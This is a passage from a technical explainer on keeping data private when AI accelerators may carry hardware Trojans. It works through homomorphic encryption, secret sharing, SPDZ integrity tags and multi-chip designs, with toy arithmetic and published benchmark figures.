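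The maker or a saboteur at the foundry could also add a Trojan that copies the data inside the processor, where they are unencrypted. The memory encryption would still work, and the attestation would still be valid.

Nothing suggests that AMD left the routing settings or the fuses unprotected on purpose. But a customer could not have told either flaw from a deliberate back door, and both remained in commercial processors for years. Shen and Qin describe the security processor and the hardware around it as proprietary black boxes. AMD published part of the security processor's firmware in 2023, and an outside researcher soon found several flaws in it. Publishing the code therefore helps outsiders find such mistakes, but it does not help them find changes to the silicon.

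An enclave is more useful to an operator who distrusts only the accelerator and has a reason to trust the main processor, perhaps because it comes from a different company. The enclave can then protect the data as long as the accelerator never receives it in readable form.

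## Running a language model on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets an accelerator compute on data without decrypting it. A trusted device sends the accelerator only encrypted data, then decrypts the result with a key that no other device has. Even if a Trojan copied everything the accelerator handled, the copies would reveal nothing about the data. However, computing on encrypted data is slow. With a mid-sized language model, the fastest published systems take tens of seconds on eight powerful graphics processors to process a short prompt, and generating each word of the answer can take minutes.

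### A toy example

The idea fits into a few lines of arithmetic modulo 1000, where only the last three digits of a result count. Let the secret key be 7. To encrypt a number *m*, the device picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and calculates

*b* = 7 × *a* + 100 × *m* + *e* (modulo 1000).

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). The factor of 100 leaves room for the error below the digit that matters.

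With *a* = 31 and *e* = 1, the number 2 becomes (31, 418), because 217 + 200 + 1 = 418. With *a* = 50 and *e* = −2, the number 1 becomes (50, 448). The accelerator, which doesn't have the key, adds the two pairs and gets (81, 866). The device then decrypts the sum:

866 − 7 × 81 = 299.

Dividing by 100 gives 2.99, which rounds to 3.

The gap between 299 and 300 is the noise, which here is the sum of the two errors. It grows as the accelerator does more work, and once it reaches 50 the result can round to the wrong number. With errors of up to 2, that could happen after adding 25 ciphertexts.

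The noise also protects the key. Without it, the device would encrypt the number 2 as (31, 417), and anyone who guessed the message could subtract 200 from 417 and divide by 31 to get the key, 7. The toy key is easy to find anyway, since there are only 1,000 possibilities. In real schemes, *a*, *b* and the key are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from such noisy equations.

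### How CKKS handles a neural network

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. It treats the noise as one more rounding error, so it would decrypt the toy sum as 2.99 instead of 3. Neural networks usually tolerate errors of this size.

CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext. A typical polynomial has 65,536 coefficients and room for 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot. A single addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. But the ciphertexts are very large. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), whose internal representation grows from about 2 MB to 1.3 GB when encrypted. The model's weights grow about 110-fold, even though they are only converted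 to the format CKKS needs and not encrypted.

Noise grows faster under multiplication than under addition. Without the key's contribution, the toy ciphertexts for 2 and 1 contain 201 and 98. Their product is 19,698 instead of 20,000, and holding a number that large requires a modulus larger than 1000. Multiplication also raises the scale from 100 to 10,000, so the accelerator divides by 100 to restore it, leaving 196.98 instead of 200. The error is now about −3 because the original errors, 1 and −2, were each multiplied by roughly the other number.

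That division also reduces the modulus by a factor of 100. A ciphertext therefore starts with a large modulus, more than 1,600 bits long for a language model, and each multiplication shortens it. The number of multiplications the ciphertext has left is called its level. The accelerator also needs evaluation keys, which the device creates in advance. With these keys, the accelerator can turn a product back into an ordinary ciphertext but can't decrypt it. For BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, Gong and colleagues counted 20.45 GB of keys.

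When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the accelerator has to refresh it, which is called bootstrapping. It first treats the ciphertext as if it had a large modulus. This adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus to the message. If the old modulus were 1,000, for example, 299 might become 2,299 or −1,701. The accelerator then removes the added multiple with a calculation on the encrypted value, which itself uses up levels and adds a little error.

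Bootstrapping often takes up most of the running time. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a setup that allowed 13 successive multiplications between bootstraps. Each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. This time depends heavily on the software. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bootstrap time of only 18.8 milliseconds on the same type of processor, with a different program and different settings.

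Additions and multiplications combine only numbers in the same slot, so the accelerator has to rotate the vector to combine numbers in different slots. Suppose it has to multiply a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the encrypted vector (5, 6). It multiplies the vector by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product. Rotations are slow and the matrices in a language model have thousands of diagonals, so researchers put much of their effort into arranging the numbers in ways that need fewer rotations.

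### Replacing softmax with polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, but language models also use functions such as softmax, which determines how much attention the model pays to each earlier token:

softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

This requires exponentials and a division. The usual solution is to replace them with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications but are accurate only within a limited range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates exp(*x*) well near zero. At *x* = 0.5 it gives 1.646, close to the true value of 1.649. At *x* = −5 it gives −12.3, although an exponential can't be negative.

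A wider range needs a polynomial with more terms, which takes more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping. Designers reduce the range by halving the inputs several times, calculating softmax for the small numbers, and then undoing each halving with the identity

softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

The range comes from running the model on sample texts and adding a safety margin. An unusual prompt can still produce a value outside the range, and the accelerator can't detect this because the value is encrypted.

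### Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor

CryptoNets, a 2016 Microsoft Research project, was one of the first neural networks to run on encrypted data. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and took about 250 seconds on a PC to process a batch of up to 4,096 images. It squared numbers instead of using functions that are difficult to compute on encrypted data, which is enough for a network with a few layers.

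In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an encrypted prompt through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion weights. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the numbers that represent each token, and encrypts them. The prompt and everything the server calculates from it remain encrypted, but the server can read the model's weights, the length of the prompt and the running time.

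Processing a prompt of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on one H100 and used up to 58.9 GiB of its memory. These figures cover only the server's work, not encryption on the user's device. Without encryption, an H100 would need at least 5 milliseconds, the time it takes to load 16 GB of weights from memory. Encryption therefore makes this step tens of thousands of times slower.

An earlier method called THOR, adapted to Llama, took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. One layer's weight multiplications took 41 seconds, about 30 of which were spent converting the weights into CKKS format, because THOR converted the same weights repeatedly. Fan and colleagues arranged the numbers so that several ciphertexts could share a converted weight, which cut the conversion time to about one second.

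The evidence on accuracy is more limited. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Replacing the difficult functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 (about 1%) on eight short samples of text. But this test ran without encryption, and the paper leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank. In a separate check with one prompt, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token. You et al. provide better evidence from their own encrypted version of the model, whose final internal values differed from the correct ones by about 0.035%.

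### Time per generated token

The 366.4 seconds are for the whole prompt, or about 2.9 seconds per token. Generating an answer takes much longer per token, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Fan and colleagues give no figure for generation.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama 3 8B, running on encrypted data, would take 5.18 to 6.79 minutes to generate each token on an Nvidia A100, an older processor than the H100, depending on how much text came before. At the lower figure, an answer of 100 tokens would take 8.6 hours. On an ordinary server processor, each token would take more than two hours. The paper calculates these times from separate measurements of the model's parts.

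*ROSETTA* combines two kinds of homomorphic encryption, CKKS and TFHE. When the model generates a single token, the division in softmax involves only a few numbers and would leave most of the slots in a CKKS ciphertext unused. *ROSETTA* can move such calculations to TFHE, which encrypts one number at a time and can look up a function's value in a table. The exponentials involve many numbers at once, so they stay in CKKS. A system that used only CKKS took 8.16 to 9.77 minutes per token on the same hardware. In a simulation without encryption, *ROSETTA* raised Llama's perplexity by 1.6% on average.

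Researchers disagree about which part most needs to get faster. Yu and colleagues found that functions such as softmax took more than 70% of the time per generated token in the CKKS system. In *MOAI* (2026), multiplying by the weights takes about 18 of the 24 seconds each Llama layer needs per token. The difference probably comes more from the programs than from the model, so there may still be a lot of time to save.

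The server also can't read the token it has produced, so in most systems the user's device decrypts the scores for all possible tokens, picks one, encrypts it and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat wanted to let the user go offline, so their server picks the token without decrypting anything. It took 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a far smaller model than Llama. Letting the user's device pick the token would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time, but the device would have had to stay online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens. Staying online is less of a problem for an edge device whose trusted part sits next to the accelerator.

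### More processors and special chips

Adding graphics processors (GPUs) speeds up prompt processing. *Cerium* (2025) reports processing a prompt with Llama 3 8B in 43 seconds on several GPUs. Fan and colleagues believe theirs was the first open-source version of Llama 3 for encrypted data, but You and colleagues also describe *Cerium*'s Llama program as open source.

The newest figures come from You et al., whose software automatically decides how to divide the work. It processed a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Sylph, a hand-tuned system, took 20 seconds on eight GPUs of another type.

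| Work | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B, prompt | Several GPUs | 43 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one generated token | One A100 | 311–407 seconds |
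| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one generated token | One H100 | 544 seconds |

Eight GPUs ran the prompt step only 3.7 times as fast as one, because many of the bootstraps can't run in parallel and the GPUs spend time exchanging large ciphertexts. Gong and colleagues got better scaling with BERT on a longer text of 2,048 tokens, where four GPUs were up to 3.86 times as fast as one.

Engineers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption. On small tasks, *Cerium* matched the speed of one such design, CraterLake, and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon, which combines several chips. All three designs' speeds are simulated. An untrusted foundry could make such a chip without endangering secrecy, because the chip would handle only ciphertext. But a fourfold speedup is small compared with a slowdown by a factor of tens of thousands.

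Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes homomorphic encryption as too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed. That is still true for a chatbot, but less clear for a task that needs only one pass through the model, such as classifying a confidential document overnight.

### Where the key goes on an edge device

An edge device can't run these systems by itself. An H100 draws 350 to 700 watts at full load, depending on the version, so running the prompt in Fan and colleagues' test could use 36 to 71 watt-hours. That is two to five times what a typical phone battery holds. The device would have to send its ciphertexts to a server or use a much smaller network.

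In either case, a trusted part of the device has to receive the unencrypted data from the sensor, encrypt them and decrypt the answer. In a camera, this could be a small separate chip between the image sensor and the accelerator. If the accelerator can access the memory where the sensor stores its pictures, it can read them before they are encrypted, so the device also needs a sound IOMMU or separate memory. Neither the trusted circuit nor the IOMMU protects against a saboteur at the foundry if it is on the same chip as the accelerator.

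Encrypting data for CKKS is also a lot of work for a small chip, and each ciphertext can be tens of megabytes. Hybrid homomorphic encryption moves most of this burden to the server. The device encrypts its data with a fast conventional cipher, which adds a stream of random-looking numbers derived from a key to the data. The device also sends the server this key, encrypted homomorphically. The server uses the encrypted key to compute an encrypted copy of the stream, then subtracts it from the data.

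For example, if the data value is 2 and the next number in the stream is 5, the device sends 7. The server has only an encrypted 5. It subtracts this from 7 to get an encrypted 2, which it can process homomorphically without learning the 2 or the 5.

In *HHEML*, Chan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the device's half of such a system on a small programmable chip. They used Pasta, a cipher made mostly of additions and multiplications so that a server can reproduce it under encryption. The chip encrypted an image of a handwritten digit in 6.5 milliseconds, including data transfer, while the software version took 356 milliseconds. The chip used about 1.5 watts, and the encrypted image was about 3 kilobytes.

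The server's half is far slower. Converting the data into homomorphic ciphertext took 9,397.5 seconds and running the network took another 54.9, more than two and a half hours in total. The new chip saved about a third of a second, so the server is the main bottleneck in these measurements, although Chan and colleagues conclude that the device is. They did show that a small device can encrypt its data quickly without using much power.

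The trusted part doesn't need a modern foundry either. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier design for the same cipher that was much faster than previous encryption hardware, even in an old 130-nanometre process. An owner could have a trusted foundry make this part on old equipment and buy the accelerator from anyone. This partly answers Porter's complaint that trusted foundries are too far behind for AI.

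A trusted processor that can encrypt an image can often analyse it as well. An ordinary embedded processor recognises a handwritten digit in a fraction of a second, so it makes no sense to encrypt the digit and send it to an untrusted accelerator. If encryption slows the accelerator by a factor of 20,000, the owner gains speed only if the accelerator is normally more than 20,000 times as fast as the trusted processor. A good laptop can run even Llama 3 8B, in compressed form, at several tokens a second. Homomorphic encryption is therefore useful mainly when the trusted processor is tiny, the model is too large for it, and the user can wait for the answer.

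Combining methods can reduce the computation needed. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS for the multiplications and a protocol between two computers for the difficult functions, but both computers must take part throughout.

### Wrong answers from a malicious chip

Fan, Yu, Kanpak, Gong and their respective colleagues all assume a semi-honest server. None of their systems would detect a wrong result returned by the server.

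A malicious chip can change the result in a chosen way without being able to read it. In the toy example, it could add 100 to the second number of the encrypted sum and return (81, 966). The device would calculate 966 − 567 = 399 and round it to 4, when the correct answer was 3.

Encryption stops some of the Trojans described earlier. HAMLOCK's circuit is triggered by unusually high values in a few neurons, which it could not detect in encrypted form. The Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues could still work if adapted to CKKS, because it replaces the network's weights, which the accelerator can still read. It could make the network misread stop signs with a certain sticker, even though the chip could not detect whether the sticker was in the picture. To catch this, the device would need a separate check or proof that the result is correct.

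### When decrypted results expose the key

A chip that follows the protocol can also be dangerous if it learns the decrypted results. In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that an attacker who has a CKKS ciphertext and its exact decryption can calculate the secret key. They recovered keys from several widely used CKKS programs.

The attack works on the toy scheme as well. The accelerator knows the encrypted sum, (81, 866). If the device publishes the unrounded result of 299, the accelerator subtracts it from 866 and gets 567. It then only has to solve

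81 × key = 567 (modulo 1000),

and the answer is 7. If the device publishes only the rounded result, 3, the same calculation starts from 866 − 300 = 566 and gives 686, which is wrong. The rounding has removed the noise, and the attacker would need to know the noise to find the key. In the toy scheme it could try the few possible errors one by one, but a real ciphertext has far too many. CKKS is vulnerable because its decrypted results include the noise.

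The simplest remedy is to keep the decrypted results secret. Kanpak and Unat point out that the attack does not apply to their system because the user never returns a decrypted result to the server. Keeping them secret may be harder on an edge device. For example, a camera might upload its exact scores to a website or store them in memory that the accelerator can reach.

If the device has to release a result, it can first add fresh random noise much larger than the original noise. In the toy example, it might add a random number between −40 and 40 to the 299. This makes the result less precise, so the designer has to start with more precision, which makes the ciphertexts larger and the computation slower. Keys can still leak if the designer bases the amount of added noise on the typical error instead of the worst case, as Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed in 2024.

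Adding noise is not enough to protect the key from a malicious chip, because the chip can return a ciphertext it made up. If it returns (100, 0), a device whose key is 7 calculates 0 − 7 × 100, which is 300 modulo 1000. An added error of up to 40 would put the published result between 260 and 340, and only a key ending in 7 could produce a result in that range. The device therefore has to verify what the chip returns before releasing anything based on it.

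## Splitting private data between computers

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each piece to a different computer. In secure multiparty computation, the computers work on their shares and exchange messages until each holds a share of the result. A single share is a random number whatever the secret is, so no amount of computing power can recover the secret from it. If the computers pool their shares, however, they can recover the secret.

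*A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* (Baranski, 2024) describes two common arrangements. In one, the user's device and a server compute together, so the device has to take part throughout. In the other, the user sends one share of the data to each of two servers, which do the computation, and trusts their operators not to collude.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

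This example again uses arithmetic modulo 1000. To share the number 7, a device picks a random number, such as 412, for the first computer and gives the second 595, because 412 + 595 = 1007, which is 7 modulo 1000. It shares the number 5 as 836 and 169. To add the two secrets, each computer adds its own shares, without sending any messages. The first gets 248 and the second 764, which together make 12. Multiplying a secret by a public number doesn't need messages either, because each computer multiplies its share by that number.

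Multiplying two secrets is harder, because each computer would need the other's shares. Donald Beaver's solution from 1991 uses two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product *c*, all prepared in advance. Each computer has a share of every number in this triple, but neither knows the numbers themselves.

Suppose the triple is (3, 4, 12) and the secrets are *x* = 7 and *y* = 5. The computers reveal only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1. These differences give nothing away, because 3 and 4 are random and secret. The product is

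*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) = 12 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 35.

Since the differences are now public, each computer can on its own calculate its share of the first three terms. One of them adds the last term.

| Number | First computer's share | Second computer's share | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 412 | 595 | 7 |
| *y* | 836 | 169 | 5 |
| *a* | 650 | 353 | 3 |
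| *b* | 230 | 774 | 4 |
| *c* | 901 | 111 | 12 |
| *xy* | 475 | 560 | 35 |

A triple is safe to use only once. If the computers used the same 3 to hide a 7 and later a 9, they would reveal 4 and 6, and anyone could see that the secrets differ by 2.

The computers can make triples together, using homomorphic encryption, or get them from a trusted dealer. A dealer saves work but may have to send a lot of data. In SIGMA, a system that uses a related kind of prepared randomness, the dealer has to send 45 GB to each computer before BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT-base, can process one text. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sending this data would take 12 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

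### One layer of a language model

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines secret sharing with CKKS in a system where the server holds the model and the user's device holds the input and the decryption key. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* that the two methods complement each other. A server can multiply large encrypted matrices without exchanging messages, while shares are better suited to comparisons and other functions that CKKS can only approximate.

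The device encrypts its input and sends it to the server. Each layer then works as follows.

1. The server multiplies the encrypted input by three weight matrices and combines two of the results into scores for how much attention each token should pay to the others.
2. The server adds a random mask to the encrypted scores and sends them to the device, which decrypts them. If a score is 12 and the mask is 640, the device gets 652 and the server keeps −640. They now have shares of 12.
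3. On these shares, they calculate a replacement for softmax, (*x* + *c*)⁵/*R*, where *c* and *R* are public constants. This takes three multiplications, for the second, fourth and fifth powers.
4. The device encrypts its share and returns it. The server adds its own share, which gives it the encrypted result, and multiplies this by the third matrix from step 1 and by more weights.
5. They convert to shares again for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Zhu and colleagues simplified it to subtracting an average and multiplying by constants, so each side can do it alone.
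6. The server multiplies the encrypted result by more weights. Next comes GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The server calculates two polynomials for the curve in between, and the two sides use shares to select the right value for each number.
7. The server multiplies by a last set of weights, and the two sides normalise the result.

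Each conversion returns the data to the server freshly encrypted, so the server never has to bootstrap. Zhu and colleagues count seven rounds of interaction per layer, three for softmax and four for GELU, in addition to the conversions.

| Model and input | Data exchanged | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms delay | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms delay | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base, 64 tokens | 1.0 GB | 1.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
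| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 2.2 GB | 2.1 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | 5.8 GB | 5.3 minutes | 12.8 minutes | 20.6 minutes |

The researchers measured the computing time on an Nvidia A100 and calculated the network time. The conversions add about 10% to the data in the table. Without any protection, BERT-base takes 4.5 milliseconds on the A100, so the private version is about 28,000 times slower even on the fastest network.

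The last two columns suggest that counting seven rounds per layer understates the number of round trips. The columns differ only in delay, by 76 milliseconds per round trip, yet BERT-base takes 4.3 minutes longer with the longer delay. That corresponds to about 3,400 round trips, while seven rounds in each of 12 layers would make only 84. Even allowing for the conversions, a single round must involve many exchanges.

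The simplified functions also reduced accuracy. The private version scored between 0.65 and 2.53 percentage points lower than an ordinary BERT-base on three standard language tests, and it needed extra training for each task.

These figures are for one pass through the model. To write a longer text, an older system must process the whole text again for every new token. Zhang and colleagues keep the encrypted intermediate results and reuse them, which made generating each token 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than with earlier systems for inputs of 128 to 512 tokens.

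### Why simple functions are expensive

An ordinary processor spends most of its time multiplying matrices and can check whether a number is negative in almost no time. With shares, this check is one of the slowest steps. Suppose the numbers from 500 to 999 stand for negative numbers. A computer that has only the share 412 cannot tell whether the secret is 7 or −7, because the answer depends on the other share. The two computers have to compare their shares piece by piece without revealing them, which takes several exchanges. GELU needs such comparisons for every number it processes, and GPT-2 applies GELU about 3.9 million times in a single run.

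*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) concludes that nonlinear functions, such as softmax and GELU, account for most of the overhead. Measurements by Lu and colleagues show that this depends on which kind of overhead is considered. Their system, BumbleBee, combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, runs on ordinary processors and needs no extra training of the model.

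| Step | GPT-2 base, time | GPT-2 base, data | LLaMA-7B, time | LLaMA-7B, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 103 s | 1.1 GB | 335 s | 2.0 GB |
| GELU or the similar SiLU | 21 s | 1.8 GB | 17 s | 2.1 GB |
| Exponentials in softmax | 15 s | 1.4 GB | 6 s | 0.1 GB |
| Other multiplications in softmax and normalisation | 18 s | 1.7 GB | 17 s | 1.9 GB |
| Whole run | 184 s | 6.6 GB | 478 s | 6.3 GB |

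The nonlinear steps caused most of the traffic, but on this fast network the matrix multiplications took most of the time. Traffic matters more on a slow connection. LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 with seven billion weights, took about eight minutes to produce one token from an eight-token prompt.

### When one computer cheats

EncFormer and BumbleBee protect the data only from semi-honest parties, and Zhang and colleagues leave malicious behaviour out of their threat model. This is typical of the field. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, only four allow for malicious ones, and the other three are unclear. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital and a cloud company that have signed a contract, but the contract can't stop a Trojan in their hardware from deviating from the protocol.

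In the worked example, the second computer's share of the answer is 560. If it reports 561, the answer becomes 36 and the first computer cannot tell that anything is wrong.

Cheating can also expose data. Suppose the second computer adds 1 to its share when the two reveal 7 − 3, so both continue with 5 instead of 4. The formula then gives 12 + 5 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 40. This result is too high by 5, which is the secret *y*. If the cheating computer receives this result and also has the correct one, it can work out *y*.

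In 2012, Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published a remedy known as SPDZ. Every secret value *v* gets a tag, α*v*, where α is a secret key. Each computer holds only a share of the value, the tag and the key, so none knows α. SPDZ works modulo a prime number because some changes would otherwise be easy to disguise.

With the prime 1009 and α equal to 20, the value 35 has the tag 700. To change 35 to 36, a computer must also raise the tag to 720 by adding exactly 20 to its share of the tag. Since α is hidden from it, its chance of guessing right is 1 in 1009. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is around 1 in 10¹⁹.

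To check a revealed value, each computer multiplies it by its own share of α and subtracts its share of the tag. The results must add up to zero. For the false value 36, they add up to 20 × 36 − 700 = 20, so the computers stop. Each computer must commit to its result before it receives the others' results, or a dishonest one could choose a number that makes the sum zero.

The computers can calculate the tag of each new result from the tags they already have. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, and for a product they also use the tags that come with the triples. A faulty triple such as (3, 4, 13) would still give a wrong answer with a valid tag, so the computers use up some triples to test others.

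Tags roughly double each computer's arithmetic during the calculation. They add little traffic, because one check can cover thousands of revealed values. Most of the extra work is in the preparation, which needs at least two tagged triples for each multiplication. EncFormer and BumbleBee would need more than tags, because in both the server does part of the calculation on encrypted data and would have to prove that it did so correctly.

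Protection against malicious behaviour may slow computation less than it used to. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses three computers to protect language models against such behaviour, and reports speeds similar to or better than those of BumbleBee and other semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2. The comparison covers only the online phase, which starts when the input arrives, and not the preparation before it. Three-computer systems also usually assume that two of the three are honest, while SPDZ needs only one honest computer.

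SPDZ detects cheating but cannot prevent it. A Trojan that corrupts one number in every run would keep the device from getting an answer, and the basic version of SPDZ does not identify the computer responsible.

### Chips from different makers

The computers can also be chips on one circuit board. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a device built from 120 smart-card chips, the type found in bank cards. Myst creates secret keys, decrypts messages and signs documents. A group of chips holds each key in shares, and the key never exists in one place. The chip that passes messages between them may also be malicious, so the others sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones.

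To create a key, each chip picks a random share and calculates a public number from it. The public key is the sum of these numbers. The chips first exchange commitments to their numbers, because otherwise a malicious chip could wait to see the other numbers and then choose its own so that it knows the public key's secret key.

Decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 1%. Signing took about 517 milliseconds for any number of chips, after a preparation step of 169 milliseconds. Only key creation slowed noticeably with more chips, taking 624 milliseconds with one, about 300 milliseconds more with three, and nearly twice as long with ten as with one. Forty groups of three chips could together decrypt 315 messages or sign 77 documents a second.

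To decrypt a message, Myst multiplies a public number by the secret key. Each chip can do this with its own share of the key, so the chips need no triples and only one round of messages. A neural network running on private data would need more communication because it also has to compare secret values and multiply them together. These operations caused most of the traffic in BumbleBee.

The owner can choose how many shares are needed to use a key. If all are needed, one honest chip is enough to keep the key secret, but any one chip can stop the device by not responding. If two out of three are enough, the device survives the loss of one chip, but two malicious chips can steal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require all the shares, because it is easier for an owner to notice that a chip has stopped working than that it is leaking secrets.

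### Hiding the trigger from the Trojan

Sharing can also make a chip easier to test, as Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert showed in 2016. Their Trojan-resilient circuits consist of several untrusted chips and a small trusted one that splits the inputs and combines the answers. Each untrusted chip receives only random-looking shares, so an attacker cannot send the Trojan a chosen pattern by showing a camera a chosen picture. The pattern can still appear by chance, but it is just as likely to appear during a test.

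A Trojan that counts operations needs a different defence. Suppose the owner tests a chip a random number of times, up to *t*, and then uses it *n* times. The chip cannot distinguish tests from real work, so a Trojan set to activate at a fixed count has at most about an *n*/*t* chance of activating during use. If the owner tests three chips, each a separately chosen random number of times, then gives them the same work and takes a majority vote, the majority can be wrong only if at least two chips fail during use. The chance of that is at most about 3(*n*/*t*)².

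If *t* is a hundred times *n*, this is 0.03%. That is practical for a chip that signs a few documents a day. But a camera that analyses 30 images a second processes about 946 million a year, and testing its chips on a hundred times as many at the same speed would take up to a century. Using more chips would shorten the tests, but they would still have to take longer than the chips' working life. The method also fails if the Trojan can receive a radio signal, because the signal would bypass the trusted chip.

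### Sharing an image between two accelerators

In a camera, a small trusted chip could split each picture into shares for two accelerators from different makers. The published systems are a poor guide to how much computation and communication this would need, because most of them (49 of the 62, according to Das and colleagues) hide the model as well as the data. If the camera's owner lets the accelerators read the weights, each can multiply its shares by the weights without triples or encryption. Each accelerator still does the full amount of arithmetic, but the two only have to exchange messages for the nonlinear functions.

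An accelerator that can read the weights can also replace them, as the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues does. Tags would very probably expose the change if only one accelerator made it, but the values and tags would still match if both contained the same Trojan and replaced the same weights.

The owner could also split the weights between the accelerators, so that neither knows them. But then every matrix multiplication needs a triple, which takes as many multiplications to prepare as the original calculation, so a trusted chip that prepared the triples would do about as much work as if it ran the network itself. Using a trusted chip makes sense only if it can prepare the triples in advance, for example at night in a camera that is busy by day. The accelerators could make the triples themselves, but only with slow cryptography such as homomorphic encryption.

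### Do the chips collude?

If the chips are compromised independently, each with probability *p*, Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of *k* chips is sound as

1 − *p*ᵏ.

With *p* = 10% and three chips, this is 99.9%. Each additional chip cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten, while the cost grows in proportion to the number of chips.

However, chips sold under different brands often share a circuit block, design software or a foundry. Most advanced AI accelerators are made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Smart cards are easier to source from different foundries, since Mavroudis and colleagues list several manufacturers that own theirs. Even so, they admit that buyers of finished chips know little about where the chips were made.

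If *q* is the probability that a common cause compromises every chip, the chance that all of them are bad is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ.

With *q* = 1%, *p* = 10% and three chips, this is about 1.1%, eleven times the risk without a common cause. Adding more chips of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%. Adding one chip with a different origin would reduce the risk more than adding ten of the same kind.

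Chips can collude without communicating with each other. Two Trojans could each send their shares out by radio, and one receiver could combine them. But the data can stay secret even if every chip contains a Trojan, as long as the Trojans belong to rivals who will not cooperate. An owner might therefore combine chips from countries hostile to each other.

Myst also relies on the operator, who chooses and sets up the chips, and on the software the chips run. A software error shared by every chip would be another common cause of failure. Homomorphic encryption protects against collusion, because any number of chips can pool their ciphertexts without learning anything as long as none has the key.

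### Is sharing cheaper than full encryption?

Published results provide little evidence on this question. Das and colleagues compared the 62 systems they reviewed in pairs, using eight criteria such as the type of attacker, the model, the network and whether the reported time includes preparation. Of the 1,891 pairs, 395 ran similar kinds of model, and only one met all eight criteria. In that pair, one team had rebuilt the other's system, and the two still disagree about whether the user's own preparation should count. The review found no reported speedup that came from a better protocol alone.

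For example, EncFormer, by Zhu and colleagues, gives BumbleBee's time for BERT-base as 4.3 minutes on a fast network, about twice its own 2.1 minutes. Lu and colleagues, who developed BumbleBee, measured 2.55 minutes with the same model, text length and network speed. By that figure, EncFormer is only about 1.2 times as fast, even though it uses a powerful graphics processor and BumbleBee does not.

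Zhu and colleagues built a second version of EncFormer with the same encryption software as two fully encrypted systems, which allows a fairer comparison of the two approaches. On a fast network, this version, which combines sharing and encryption, took 180 seconds to run one layer of BERT-base. The fully encrypted systems took 344 and 623 seconds, including 104 and 338 seconds of bootstrapping. On the slowest network, EncFormer took 218 seconds, still faster than both. Zhu and colleagues measured the competing systems themselves, but EncFormer's advantage has a clear cause, since sharing removes the need to bootstrap.

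For larger models, Das and colleagues collected published times per token and extrapolated them to a model with 70 billion weights. Besides SIGMA and BumbleBee, they included PUMA, which shares data among three computers, and NEXUS, which uses only encryption.

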